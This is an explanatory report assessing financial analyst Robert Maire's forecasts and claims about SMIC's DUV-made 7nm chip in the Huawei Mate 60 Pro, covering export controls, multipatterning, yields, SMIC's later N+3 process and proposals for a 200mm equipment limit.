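# Robert Maire on SMIC's 7nm Chip in the Huawei Mate 60 Pro

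## Who is Robert Maire, and what had he expected of SMIC before the Mate 60 Pro?

Robert Maire is a financial analyst who covers the companies that build chipmaking machines. On 20 September 2023 he published *Has U.S. already lost Chip war to China?*, a commentary on a new Chinese smartphone, the Huawei Mate 60 Pro. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC had made the phone's main processor, which belonged to a class of chip that the United States had been trying since 2020 to keep China from making. Maire (2023) argued that Washington had misjudged which machines such a chip requires and that the necessary ones had kept shipping. If the goal was to keep China out of 5G and AI, he wrote, the United States had already lost. He had been writing about SMIC for years and had previously thought its prospects were much worse.

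Maire is president of Semiconductor Advisors, a registered investment adviser. According to the biography published by SEMI, the chip equipment industry's trade association, he was among the first Wall Street analysts to cover equipment makers, and did so for more than 20 years at Morgan Stanley, DLJ, Bear Stearns and Needham. He also raised billions of dollars for companies such as Applied Materials, KLA and ASML, according to the biography. He publishes a newsletter, Semiwatch, and the industry website SemiWiki reposts his notes.

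Maire writes for investors in the companies that the export controls affect, and his notes end with a passage headed "The stocks". In September 2023 he warned there that tighter sanctions might now reach Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States, and Tokyo Electron and ASM International abroad. These readers want a view on the day the news breaks. That matters when judging his two important forecasts, which he made from press reports before any government had published the rules in question.

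### Some chipmaking terms

Chipmakers call each generation of their technology a node, such as 14nm, 7nm or 5nm. A smaller number means more densely packed transistors, but the number does not match any length on the chip. A foundry is a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. The leading foundry is TSMC of Taiwan, and China's most advanced is SMIC, the Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation.

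A chip factory, or fab, builds chips layer by layer on a round silicon wafer, 300mm across for advanced chips and often 200mm (8 inches) for older ones. For each layer, a lithography machine, or scanner, projects a pattern onto the wafer, and the wavelength of its light limits how fine the pattern can be. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion scanners, which Maire calls "193", send 193-nanometre light through a layer of water. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use 13.5-nanometre light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. In Light Reading's *Huawei's 5G phones and the cost to China's biggest chipmaker*, an ASML spokesperson compares DUV to a thick marker and EUV to a fine ballpoint. A fab without EUV scanners can still produce fine layers by multipatterning, or building one layer in several coarser steps.

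The scanner only draws the pattern. Deposition tools add thin films to the wafer, and etch tools remove them. Metrology tools measure the patterns, and inspection tools find defects. Engineers rely on both to raise the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work.

### The phone and the chip

Huawei launched the phone on 29 August 2023, while US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department runs the export controls, was visiting China. *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the launch as Huawei's return to the 5G phone business after the controls had nearly shut it out for years.

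TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to learn how they were made, had a phone in its Ottawa laboratory within days. The processor was the Kirin 9000S, designed by Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon. TechInsights identified SMIC as the manufacturer from features on the die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. The die measured 107 square millimetres, compared with 105 for the older Kirin 9000. Analysts then measured the spacing of the transistor gates, the fins (the upright ridges of silicon that form the transistors) and the lowest layers of wiring. The spacings were smaller than in SMIC's 14nm chips and larger than in 5nm chips. The analysts concluded that this was a 7nm chip, made with the process SMIC calls N+2.

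SMIC had made 7nm chips before the Mate 60 Pro. In July 2022, TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* reported the earlier N+1 process in a bitcoin mining machine. Bloomberg's *China’s Top Chipmaker Makes Big Tech Advances Despite US Curbs* (2022) reported that week that SMIC had probably advanced by two generations. The mining company dated production to July 2021, according to SemiAnalysis' *China’s SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs* (2022). SMIC had announced a 7nm process in early 2020, but Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights admitted in *SEMICON West. SMIC’s 7nm Chips. EUV changing Fab Economics* that many people, himself included, had not believed it was commercially feasible.

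It was reasonable to discount the bitcoin chip, which covered only 19.3 square millimetres, less than a fifth of the Kirin's area, and lacked the dense on-chip memory (SRAM) that a phone processor needs. In *SMIC's Next Generation Process*, a question-and-answer page from TechInsights, Abt expected SMIC's output to be very limited. Some engineers also doubted the 7nm label. Scotten Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, pointed out that the fins were further apart than on TSMC's 10nm process. The Kirin removed much of this doubt because it was a large chip with embedded SRAM, in a phone that Huawei meant to sell by the million. According to TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm N+2 in Huawei Mate 60 Pro*, it was the first commercial chip of its kind that the company had identified from a Chinese foundry.

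### The controls in force by September 2023

Most of the American measures work through licences. The Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign companies, and an exporter needs a licence from the department to sell controlled goods to anyone on it. How much a listing hurts a company therefore depends on how officials decide the licence applications. CSIS describes most of the sequence below. *Commerce adds seventy seven parties to export blacklist*, a client note by the law firm Hughes Hubbard, describes the letters of September 2020.

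| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| May 2019 | The United States puts Huawei on the Entity List. |
| Early 2020 | The Dutch government reportedly agrees, informally, to withhold EUV scanners from China. |
| May and August 2020 | The United States extends the Huawei rules to chips that foreign foundries make with US technology, which cuts Huawei off from TSMC. |
| September 2020 | Commerce tells certain exporters by letter that they need licences to ship a range of goods to SMIC. |
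| 18 December 2020 | The United States puts SMIC on the Entity List. |
| 7 October 2022 | The United States restricts equipment, parts and expert help for any Chinese fab that makes logic chips at 16nm or below. |
| Late July 2023 | Japan's licence requirement for chipmaking equipment takes effect. |
| September 2023 | The Dutch licence requirement for the most advanced DUV immersion scanners takes effect. |

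The October 2022 rules were the most ambitious. The Reuters report *U.S. aims to hobble China's chip industry with sweeping new export rules* (Nellis, Freifeld and Alper, 2022) says that earlier that year the government had already sent letters to KLA, Lam and Applied Materials that effectively halted their shipments to Chinese-owned fabs producing advanced logic chips. According to CSIS, the Biden administration wanted to slow SMIC down and hoped that a lack of parts and maintenance would even push Chinese manufacturing back to a level before 14nm.

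### December 2020: "frozen in time" at 14nm

Maire had expected something like that outcome two years earlier. In *Noose tightens on SMIC*, posted on SemiWiki on 1 December, Maire (2020) responded to reports that the outgoing Trump administration would blacklist the company. He called the coming ban on equipment sales "the equivalent of a death sentence" for SMIC's progress to finer nodes. At best, he wrote, the company could stay "frozen in time" at roughly 14nm.

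Maire anticipated the objection that SMIC might get further by multipatterning. He answered that multipatterning takes more deposition and etch tools, and SMIC would not have enough access to them. The Chinese toolmaker AMEC could sell it some. Tokyo Electron, Hitachi and ASM International might help briefly, but they could not supply everything a fab needs.

Maire did not mention EUV in the note. This counts in his favour, because in September 2023 he blamed "many in the industry and the US government" for assuming that a fab without EUV could not get past 14nm or 10nm. He had reached the same 14nm limit himself, but by different reasoning. The tools he named as the bottleneck in 2020 are among those he said in 2023 that SMIC had obtained.

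In 2020, Maire predicted that SMIC would face a freeze and also lose spare parts, upgrades and service from American suppliers. He compared it to Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory chip company whose American suppliers flew their staff out the day after a US ban. He thought SMIC would fail more slowly because it could hire the service engineers who had lost their jobs, but that without parts the fab would become non-functional "relatively quickly", yields would fall and progress would reverse. He was less worried about China's older 200mm fabs, which could buy on the second-hand market.

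Maire stated two conditions for this forecast. The first was that suppliers would get no licences. He had always doubted that they would, and he now called the question "obviously moot" because he thought a blacklist overrode a licence. The second was that the government would not delay the ban by several months. If it did, he expected SMIC to stock up, leaving the blacklist "toothless".

The condition about licences failed almost at once. The reports Maire was reading concerned a Defense Department list of "Communist Chinese military companies". The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that a presidential order barred Americans from buying shares in companies on that list, which is different from selling them machines. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2020) did act on equipment on 18 December, but it announced a presumption of denial only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10nm or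 below. Officials would consider everything else case by case.

Readers had told Maire that the blacklist affected only SMIC's stock. Two days after the announcement, in *SMIC Blacklist puts ASML in Jam*, Maire (2020) replied that the government had confirmed his prediction. He was right that Washington would go after SMIC's equipment as well as its shares. But he was wrong on his main point, because licences were still available, Commerce often granted them, and SMIC bought heavily before and after the listing. His remark about a toothless blacklist describes what followed better than his headline prediction does. If the mining company's date is correct, SMIC was producing 7nm chips about seven months after he wrote that it could not get beyond 14nm.

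### October 2022: a "fuzzy line"

By the time of the October 2022 rules, Maire had become more careful about licences. In *Semiconductor China Syndrome Meltdown and Mayhem*, Maire (2022) called 14nm "a very fuzzy line", because equipment that can make 14nm chips could mean lithography alone or could include tools that are decades old. He declined to estimate the damage and wrote that anyone who claimed to know the exact impact was lying. He thought it could range from almost nothing to a virtual ban on doing business with China, and that nobody would know until Commerce began to approve or refuse licence applications.

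Maire had also worked on SMIC's stock market flotation, when China could buy only equipment two generations behind the newest, and had watched that restriction gradually disappear.

Maire had not changed his view on spare parts. Three days later, in *Chip Train Wreck Worsens*, Maire (2022) again cited Jinhua and predicted that Chinese fabs cut off from American parts and service would "start to unravel" very quickly. CSIS found that SMIC's best process had instead improved since the rules came in. Part of the reason, according to Fuller (2023) in *Tech War or Phony War?*, is that American licensing of chipmaking tools stayed "surprisingly loose" after October 2022.

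### February 2023: back to 28nm

Maire (2023) made his other detailed forecast on 1 February 2023, in *U.S., Japan & Dutch versus China Chips*. He was responding to a deal of 27 January in which the Netherlands and Japan joined the United States in barring some shipments of advanced chipmaking machinery to China. Swanson (2023) reported the deal in the New York Times, in *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing Chinas Access*, using unnamed sources because the governments had not announced it.

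The news reports caught his attention because they mentioned immersion scanners as well as EUV. He argued in the note on SemiWiki that without immersion, Chinese fabs could not reasonably use double or quadruple patterning to get near EUV dimensions, "even at ridiculously low yields". A ban would push them back to "28NM type technology". He expected the ban to spread to other tools. If ASML and Nikon could not sell immersion scanners, it would make sense to stop KLA from selling inspection tools of the same generation, and Tokyo Electron, Lam and ASM International would probably lose sales as well.

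He also did not think China could build substitutes soon enough to be useful. He expected copying American, Japanese and Dutch tools to take decades, by which time the rest of the world would be decades further ahead. He granted that China might copy some deposition and etch tools, but thought it would be harder to reproduce the lenses from Zeiss and Nikon, the millions of lines of code in a KLA inspection machine, and a workforce with decades of practice. He noted that EUV had taken more than 35 years to develop. He thought China might catch up one day, but "likely not in most of our lifetimes".

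The February note already contains much of what Maire would say in September. By claiming that an immersion ban would end multipatterning, he implicitly accepted that multipatterning with immersion scanners works. This was already public knowledge in his circle. SemiWiki had published the Jones article on SMIC's 7nm process five months earlier, in September 2022. Between February and September 2023, Maire changed his mind far more about whether the controls were working than about how a 7nm chip is made.

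The condition this time was that governments would actually ban immersion scanners, and he added that "we have yet to see the details". SemiAnalysis' *The gaps in the new china lithography*, a newsletter piece on the same deal, was warier and judged the restrictions "extremely limited". The Dutch government issued its rules in June 2023, as ChinaTalk's *Litho World & Commerce* notes, and they were much narrower than the ban Maire had imagined. They required a licence only for the most advanced immersion models and let companies complete deliveries under existing licences until 1 January 2024. They also applied only to new sales, so the scanners already in Chinese fabs stayed there.

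The Mate 60 Pro therefore could not test the 28nm forecast. Huawei was selling the phone before the Dutch rules took effect, and SMIC must have made the processors even earlier, when it could buy immersion scanners from ASML more or less freely. But the chip was evidence against the 14nm ceiling predicted in 2020, and against the idea that a fab under American sanctions soon fails.

In the months in between, Maire's attention shifted to what China could still buy. In March 2023 he expected restrictions to be tightened further to close loopholes, and in May, writing about Applied Materials, he remarked that China seemed to be "buying anything they are allowed to buy". His September note opened with "This wasn't supposed to happen", which applies to his own expectations as well as Washington's. In it he recalled suggesting earlier that the sanctions were porous, but he did not mention that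 he had once expected SMIC to stop at 14nm.

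## How can a 7nm chip be made without EUV, and was Maire's explanation right?

According to Maire, nobody knew whether EUV would be ready in time when work on 7nm began around 2013, so TSMC, Intel and Samsung developed 7nm along two parallel paths, one using EUV and the other using multipatterning on DUV scanners. Several chipmakers went on to make 7nm chips by multipatterning, which he called the industry's "dirty little secret". SMIC could do the same because many engineers had moved there from TSMC and had probably brought their knowledge with them. He thought the added cost would be modest, since a DUV scanner costs less than a quarter as much as an EUV scanner. He did not know the yield, but he expected SMIC to improve it with the metrology and inspection tools it could still buy. He also expected SMIC to reach 5nm by the same method.

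### How multipatterning works

Chip layers consist largely of parallel lines. The distance from one line to the next is the pitch, and half of it, the half-pitch, is roughly the width of a line. An optical formula gives the finest half-pitch that a scanner can print in one exposure:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / NA

NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. The water in an immersion scanner raises it to 1.35. The factor k1 reflects how blurry an image the engineers can tolerate, and it cannot fall below 0.25 for a single exposure. With a k1 of 0.28, the half-pitch is 0.28 × 193 / 1.35, or about 40 nm, so the lines repeat every 80 nm. ChinaTalk puts the practical limit slightly lower, at a k1 of 0.27 and a half-pitch of 38 nm. An EUV scanner with an NA of 0.33 would reach a half-pitch of about 11 nm at a k1 of 0.28.

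A 7nm chip needs lines much closer together than 80 nm. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) compares SMIC's N+2 process with its successor. Based on that comparison, the lowest wires in N+2 are about 40 nm apart.

The most direct method is to expose and etch the same layer more than once. Engineers divide the pattern between two masks, each with every other line at an 80 nm pitch. They coat the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive film, then expose the first mask and etch its lines into a hard layer underneath. Then they coat the wafer again and repeat the process with the second mask, shifted by 40 nm. The new lines have to land midway between the old ones. If they land 4 nm off, the 20 nm gap on one side shrinks to 16 nm and the other grows to 24 nm. Engineers call this positioning error overlay. ChinaTalk says that a handful of critical layers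 at 7nm needed three or four passes through the scanner, more than anyone had attempted with immersion lithography.

Self-aligned double patterning avoids much of the overlay problem by using a single exposure for the lines:

1. The scanner prints lines at an 80 nm pitch, and the fab turns them into temporary ridges.
2. A deposition tool covers the ridges, including their sides, with a thin film of even thickness.
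3. An etch tool removes the film from the flat surfaces and leaves it standing on the sides of the ridges.
4. Another etch removes the ridges themselves. Each ridge leaves two thin walls behind, so the walls are 40 nm apart.
5. The walls then act as the mask for etching the layer below.

In quadruple patterning, the fab uses the walls as a new set of ridges and repeats the process, which brings the pitch down to 20 nm. The thickness of the film now determines where the lines fall. But the method produces only long, regular lines. The fab needs further exposures to cut them where the circuit has gaps, and it still has to align those cuts with the lines.

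Ahmad and Wagner found an example of quadruple patterning in the fins of a newer SMIC chip. In both its logic and its memory, the fin positions fit a grid of lines 128 nm apart that quadruple patterning turns into fins 32 nm apart. Such measurements can distinguish double from quadruple patterning, but they cannot show which light the scanner used. The belief that SMIC has no EUV scanners is based on the export ban.

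Every added step is another chance to ruin a chip. Suppose multipatterning adds 30 steps. If 99% of chips survive each step, about 74% survive all 30 (0.99^30 ≈ 0.74). If 99.9% survive each step, about 97% survive all 30. These figures are hypothetical, but they show why small improvements in each step matter so much and why Maire emphasized inspection tools so heavily.

### Who had made 7nm chips without EUV?

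The historical part of Maire's case is mostly right. TSMC's original 7nm process, N7, used only DUV scanners. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) wrote in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* that TSMC used an ASML immersion model, the 1980i, to make more than 100,000 N7 wafers a month at very high yield. Intel used the same series for the process it markets as comparable to 7nm. In *China’s SMIC Plays 7 nm Card*, a TechInsights commentary on the Huawei phone, James also named TSMC and Intel as companies that had made 7nm products without EUV. TSMC introduced EUV in a later version, N7+, while Samsung used it in its 7nm process from the launch in 2018.

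Two of the three companies Maire named shipped 7nm chips without EUV. That fits his account of two parallel paths but does not prove that all three companies developed both.

Maire may have simplified what officials believed. In ChinaTalk's account, the Commerce Department pressed for the EUV ban because it thought EUV made 7nm possible "at volume scale". Maire attacked the broader belief that a fab without EUV cannot get past 14nm or 10nm at all. A few working chips would not disprove the department's belief, but TSMC's N7 does, because TSMC produced it in very large volumes before it offered any EUV process. In September 2023, it was still unclear whether SMIC could also make 7nm chips in volume without EUV.

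Maire's comparison with GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, is weaker. He wrote that SMIC had done what GlobalFoundries "seemingly can't", but the same note says GlobalFoundries had given up EUV and research voluntarily. When the company suspended its 7nm programme in August 2018, the main reason it gave was that the investment was too large for the business it expected. It had planned to make the first version with DUV alone. Its retreat is therefore better evidence of the cost of competing at 7nm than of a need for EUV. State support can allow a foundry to continue despite that cost.

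### Cost, know-how and yield

Maire doubted ASML's argument that EUV was significantly cheaper at 7nm. He cited "a number of public papers" that found multipatterning cheaper, but did not name them. He agreed that EUV was definitely cheaper at 5nm. TSMC's success with N7 partly supports him, because it shows that a company with paying customers could afford multipatterning, but it does not show which method cost less.

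The price of a scanner is a poor guide to the cost of making chips with it. A machine at a quarter of the price loses its cost advantage if a layer has to go through it four times and it runs no faster. The fab also has to pay for the extra deposition, etching and inspection. But immersion scanners are fast, and many layers on a 7nm chip need only one exposure.

To estimate how many scanners SMIC would need, Patel and colleagues counted more than 60 lithography layers in its 7nm process and assumed that each scanner could expose about 165 wafer layers an hour, half of what ASML advertised for its latest model. They had heard that SMIC's first 7nm fab would have 15 immersion scanners. Running all month without a break, these could expose about 1.8 million wafer layers, enough for roughly 30,000 finished wafers. The estimate leaves no room for breakdowns or repeated work, and the number of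 scanners was hearsay. Still, it suggests that SMIC would have had enough scanners to make more than token quantities.

For 5nm, Patel and colleagues expected the lack of EUV to raise lithography costs by 55% to 60%. Lithography is only about 30% of the cost of processing a 5nm wafer, so processing each wafer would cost a little under 20% more. The cost of a working chip also depends on yield. If a wafer costs 20% more and only half as many chips on it work, each working chip costs 2.4 times as much. Yield therefore matters much more than the scanner price in Maire's argument.

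His point about former TSMC staff is plausible but hard to test. Patel and colleagues also mentioned SMIC's many recruits from TSMC. N+2 cannot be an exact copy of TSMC's N7. Ahmad and Wagner found that N+2 has three wires in its second-lowest layer for every two transistor gates, an arrangement that TSMC adopted only after N7. *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*, from the German technology site heise online, repeats a common claim that N+2 is a close copy. Recruits could have taught SMIC a great deal without copying the layout, but two fabs using the same scanners will also arrive at some of the same solutions independently.

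Maire was right that more measurement could improve yield, and ChinaTalk explains how. Fabs normally let a wafer pass through any of several matched scanners, which nearly doubles the overlay error compared with using one machine throughout. A fab that cares less about cost can print a wafer's most difficult layers on one scanner, run it more slowly and measure the wafer's position at more points. It can also check the pattern in the photoresist before etching and, if the pattern is misplaced, strip the resist and print it again with corrections. All this uses up capacity; if 30% of wafers go through lithography twice, for example, the fab needs 30% more scanners.

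SMIC seems to have done fairly well with N+2. Patel and colleagues rejected claims that only 10% of the chips worked. Citing sources in China, they reported a defect density of about 0.14 (the usual unit is defects per square centimetre). In the simplest model, the share of chips without a defect is e^(−area × defect density), which gives about 86% for the 107-square-millimetre chip in the Mate 60 Pro. A yield of 10% would require more than two defects per square centimetre. Patel and colleagues had only "a few soft remarks" as evidence, and they did not know how many defect-free chips were too slow or used too much power. But the clean structures in the TechInsights images and the small differences between phones were also signs of a reasonably good process.

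### Did SMIC reach 5nm?

Maire wrote, "Don't be surprised when SMIC does 5NM". He expected this in the "not too distant future", using a complicated process that would cost more than EUV and probably have lower yields. *SMIC Well on Its Way to 5-nm Breakthrough, Observers Say* (Patterson, 2023), published the same day as Maire's note, quoted TSMC's former chief legal counsel, Dick Thurston, who had no doubt that SMIC would make 5nm chips without EUV. James thought multipatterning might even stretch to 3nm. Patel and colleagues made the most testable prediction, expecting a "true 5nm" chip in 2025 or 2026 if the restrictions did not change. They thought a 5nm process with more than 130 million transistors per square millimetre was possible without EUV.

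In the first half of 2025, rumours said that a new Huawei laptop contained a 5nm-class chip made on SMIC's next process, N+3. TechInsights examined the chip and found the same N+2 process as in the Mate 60 Pro. Its report *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (2025) described N+3 as SMIC's 5nm node and noted that it "remains elusive".

N+3 appeared late that year in the Kirin 9030, the processor of Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), of 11 December, described the process as an extension of SMIC's 7nm technology, denser than N+2 but "significantly less scaled" than the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. A week later, TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) referred to performance "approaching 5nm-class technology", but by January the title of TechInsights' next report on the chip labelled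 the process "SMIC 7nm N+3".

Ahmad and Wagner published much more detail in June 2026. They call N+3 SMIC's third-generation 7nm process, compare it with TSMC's N6, and sketch a possible successor, N+4. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* reports that N6, an improved 7nm process, uses EUV for several layers.

| | TSMC N6 | SMIC N+3 | SMIC N+4 (estimate) |
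|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 57 nm | 57 nm | 54 nm |
| Height of a standard logic cell | 240 nm | 228 nm | 198 nm |
| Pitch of the lowest wires | about 40 nm | 32.5 nm | – |
| Million transistors per square millimetre | 107.7 | 113.4 | 137.8 |

The 32.5 nm wiring pitch attracted headlines because it is finer than the 36 nm pitch in the same layer of Intel's newest processors, which are made on the far more advanced 18A process. But these wires only connect transistors within a logic cell, the small standard block designers use to build circuits. The number of cells that fit on a chip depends mainly on cell height and gate pitch. N+3 has the same gate pitch as N6 and cells that are 5% shorter, and its transistor density is 5% higher. The fine wires helped SMIC reach that density with DUV. They are too close together for double patterning, so SMIC had to use quadruple patterning where TSMC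 could use double. The next layers up, at 38 and 40 nm, are about as fine as double patterning allows.

By this evidence SMIC has not reached 5nm. N+3's density is about 13% below what Patel and colleagues had in mind in 2023, and about 18% below the estimate for N+4, which Ahmad and Wagner put on a par with TSMC's N5. Performance does not make up for the lower density. Apple's M1 processor, which TSMC made on N5 in 2020, is 57% faster than the Kirin 9030 in integer calculations when one main core of each runs at about 4.5 watts. Some of that gap comes from Apple's core design, so the difference due to manufacturing is smaller.

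SMIC publishes no yield estimates for N+3, and those from other sources differ widely. SemiWiki's *China's largest foundry SMIC to start full-scale 5nm operation next year*, a repost of a Korean press report, puts the expected 5nm yield at around 30% and the price 50% above TSMC's. Sohail's *SMIC's Current 5nm Yields Rumored To Be In The 60-70 Percent Range*, from July 2025, relays a tipster's much higher figure, which others disputed. Both estimates predate the Kirin 9030. If they applied to a chip of its size, about 140 square millimetres, the simple defect model would give about 0.86 defects per square centimetre at a 30% yield and 0.25 to 0.36 at 60–70%. Even the higher yields would mean roughly twice the defect density reported for N+2 in 2023.

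Later evidence is less precise but supports the same conclusion. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, still regards N+2 as China's most stable and highest-yielding advanced process. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) accepts that N+3 can produce a phone chip of production quality, but expects low yields on the much larger chips for data centres. Maire was therefore broadly right about the difficulties, and right that SMIC would keep advancing without EUV, but he was too optimistic about how far it would get, at least in the first three years.

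He may still be right about 5nm itself. Ahmad and Wagner think each change needed for N+4 is plausible, but that making them all would be harder than moving from N+2 to N+3, because more layers would need quadruple patterning. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, expects Huawei to use N+4 in an AI chip due in late 2028. That would be five years after Maire's note and eight years after TSMC's 5nm chips reached the market.

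In the meantime, Huawei has found another way to fit more transistors into a phone. It introduced the Kirin 9050 Pro in September 2026 and said that the chip's higher density comes from stacking two layers of circuits, without a finer manufacturing process (TechNode, 2026). The Chinese video channel Geekerwan had a laboratory cut the chip open. *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* (Bùi) reports that the upper piece of silicon is made on N+3 and the lower one on N+2, although neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this.

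## Why did Maire say the controls leaked, and what did he want instead?

Maire deduced from the phone chip itself that the controls leaked. SMIC could only have made the chip by multipatterning, which takes advanced deposition, etch and metrology tools. Applied Materials, Lam, KLA and a few foreign rivals dominate the supply of those tools, so the tools must have been reaching China. He called SMIC's ability to make 7nm chips "the proof of the porosity".

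A chip can show what equipment a fab has, but not when the equipment arrived. TechInsights had already found a 7nm SMIC chip in July 2022, before the October 2022 rules. If SMIC had bought its tools by then, the Mate 60 Pro is not evidence that those rules leaked.

### When did SMIC get its tools?

SMIC could buy most equipment freely until September 2020, and much of it under licence afterwards. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, gives licence figures for two toolmakers. One applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates between January 2021 and December 2024. The Commerce Department approved 110 and denied 22, and the rest were still pending or had been returned without a decision. The other company applied for 66, of which Commerce approved 39 and denied five. Of the applications it decided, Commerce approved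 83% of the first company's and 89% of the second's.

The committee thinks the approved exports were very likely not advanced tools, but fabs can use some of the same equipment at both 14nm and 7nm. The committee calls such equipment "node-agnostic". An etch tool that works at both nodes, for example, is not "uniquely required" for 7nm, so the December 2020 presumption of denial did not cover it.

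Fuller has more direct evidence. In September 2023 a source close to American toolmakers told him that Commerce was widely approving licences with little regard for its own technical standards. SMIC also used the names of its older fabs to order equipment that only its advanced Shanghai fab could plausibly use. Other companies, some of them probably SMIC subsidiaries, bought spare parts for the Shanghai fab. One of these companies was right beside SMIC's Beijing fab. Fuller concluded that the Mate 60 Pro chip was a direct result of loose licensing.

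His account relies on anonymous interviews, and his sales figures only partly support it. American toolmakers sold less to China for most of the nine months after October 2022, and their sales didn't jump until the third quarter of 2023. A wafer spends months in a fab, so machines delivered during that jump came too late to make chips for the phones that went on sale in August. SMIC probably made the first Kirin 9000S chips largely with tools it had bought before October 2022, some freely and some under licence.

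The chip was therefore better evidence against the 2020 blacklist than against the 2022 rules. The case against the 2022 rules depends more on what China bought afterwards. Apricitas' *The US-China Chip War is Escalating* reports that Chinese imports of American chipmaking tools fell at first and then recovered to their earlier level, while imports from all countries reached a record. Much of this trade was legal. Patel and colleagues, also writing after the phone's release, blamed the Commerce Department for setting its standards too loosely. Maire's word "porous" covers both loose standards and the failure to stop forbidden goods.

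### Where can a government draw the line?

Maire thought lithography was the easy case because there was a "clear, crisp line" between EUV and 193nm tools. He saw no such line for deposition, etch and metrology. Toolmakers have often stopped making their older models, so a customer with an older process may get a current machine that the maker has restricted in software. In many cases, he wrote, the difference between an advanced tool and a less capable one is just a "software switch". A rule that permits the restricted version therefore works only if nobody unlocks it.

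Maire gave no example, but lithography provides one. EUV and DUV scanners are easy to tell apart, but SMIC makes its 7nm chips with DUV, and regulators have struggled to distinguish one immersion DUV scanner from another. The October 2022 rules were supposed to cover scanners that could print features of 45 nm or smaller. According to Fuller, officials calculated the resolution with a k1 of 0.35. For an immersion scanner, that gives 0.35 × 193 / 1.35, or about 50 nm, when the real limit is about 38 nm, so the rule covered no immersion scanners.

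The Dutch then tried a limit based on overlay. Their 2023 rule covered machines that could align layers to within 1.5 nm, which left out ASML's 1980i, the model TSMC had used for its 7nm chips. In October 2023 the United States raised the limit to 2.4 nm, which included the 1980i. Fuller expected ASML and Nikon to respond by shipping such scanners with software that kept them from aligning layers well enough for 7nm, which would apply Maire's idea of a software switch to a scanner.

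The American rule required a licence for the 1980i only if it was going to certain advanced fabs, so other Chinese buyers could still order it. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that Chinese orders nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. China's share of the immersion scanners ASML sold rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024. McGuire (2025), in *Protecting the Foundation*, told a House subcommittee that China bought 90 of these scanners in 2024, compared with 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. So one of the largest gaps was in lithography, where Maire had seen the least ambiguity.

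### What would a 200mm limit cover?

Maire instead proposed letting China buy only equipment for 200mm wafers. He called this "the only sure way to limit technology", because it would be "not porous and easily verifiable". An inspector can see what wafer size a machine takes, and software cannot change it. The limit would also apply to every type of tool, so nobody would have to decide whether a particular etch machine was good enough for 7nm.

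Two years later the Select Committee proposed much the same rule, for all tools "capable of processing 300 mm" wafers. It called the rule virtually impossible to design around. Officials would approve licences only where a Chinese company already made a comparable tool in substantial quantity.

This simple limit would affect much more than leading-edge chips. A 300mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 200mm one and yields many more chips for each pass through the fab, so chipmakers use the larger size for many older kinds of chip too. The committee says that 300mm wafers are common in fabs making chips at about 90nm and below, and that chips at 40nm and below are made only on 300mm wafers. A 200mm limit would therefore cover SMIC's 28nm production as well as its 7nm line, along with modern memory, including CXMT's DRAM (working memory) and YMTC's NAND (storage).

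McGuire supports the proposal partly for that reason. He cites a projection that China's share of the world's mature chips, those at 28nm and older, will rise from 34% in 2023 to 47% in 2027, and he thinks only withholding equipment can slow the increase. He also estimates that a fab with only Chinese tools could probably make nothing finer than 90nm, which first reached the market in 2004. A 300mm ban would thus begin roughly at the limit of what China's own tools can make. But a government that wants only to keep China from making AI chips would also block a great deal of ordinary trade in chips for cars and appliances.

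The ban would also cost toolmakers a lot of money. The five largest (Applied Materials, Lam, KLA, ASML and Tokyo Electron) had $38 billion in revenue from China in their 2024 financial years, 39% of their total. That includes 200mm tools and servicing, so the loss would be somewhat smaller. Some of the sales would move elsewhere. According to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told investors in July 2024 that the company forecasts demand from the number of wafers the world needs, wherever the fabs are. It is plausible that sales would move in the long run, but customers would need years to build the replacement fabs. The ban also wouldn't affect the 300mm machines already in China unless governments stopped companies from servicing them.

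### One scanner or every tool?

Maire also argued that China would find it "a lot easier" to develop one new lithography tool than to copy lithography, deposition, etch, metrology and everything else, so "the real sanction would be across the board". The comparison is almost true by definition, because his longer list includes lithography. It does not show that a scanner is easy to develop, or that adding other tools to the ban would hold China back much further.

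Market data suggest that the scanner is the hardest part. Dohmen and Feldgoise (2026), in *Inside Beijing’s Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*, used figures from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) to estimate the share of world sales that Chinese companies held in 2025:

| Type of tool | Chinese share of world sales, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Chemical mechanical planarization (polishing wafers flat) | 12.6% |
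| Etch and clean | 10.2% |
| Deposition | 9.8% |
| Lithography | 0.2% |

China's share of deposition tools had grown by 2.4 percentage points in a year. The lithography figure slightly understates China's position, since world sales include very expensive EUV scanners that China cannot buy. But progress on DUV has been slow too. Tom's Hardware reports that SMEE, China's main scanner maker, announced an immersion model for 28nm chips in 2023 but has never deployed it. The most advanced scanner it ships is a 90nm-class machine without immersion. Another Chinese company, Yuliangsheng, had reportedly built a DUV prototype that SMIC was testing in 2025.

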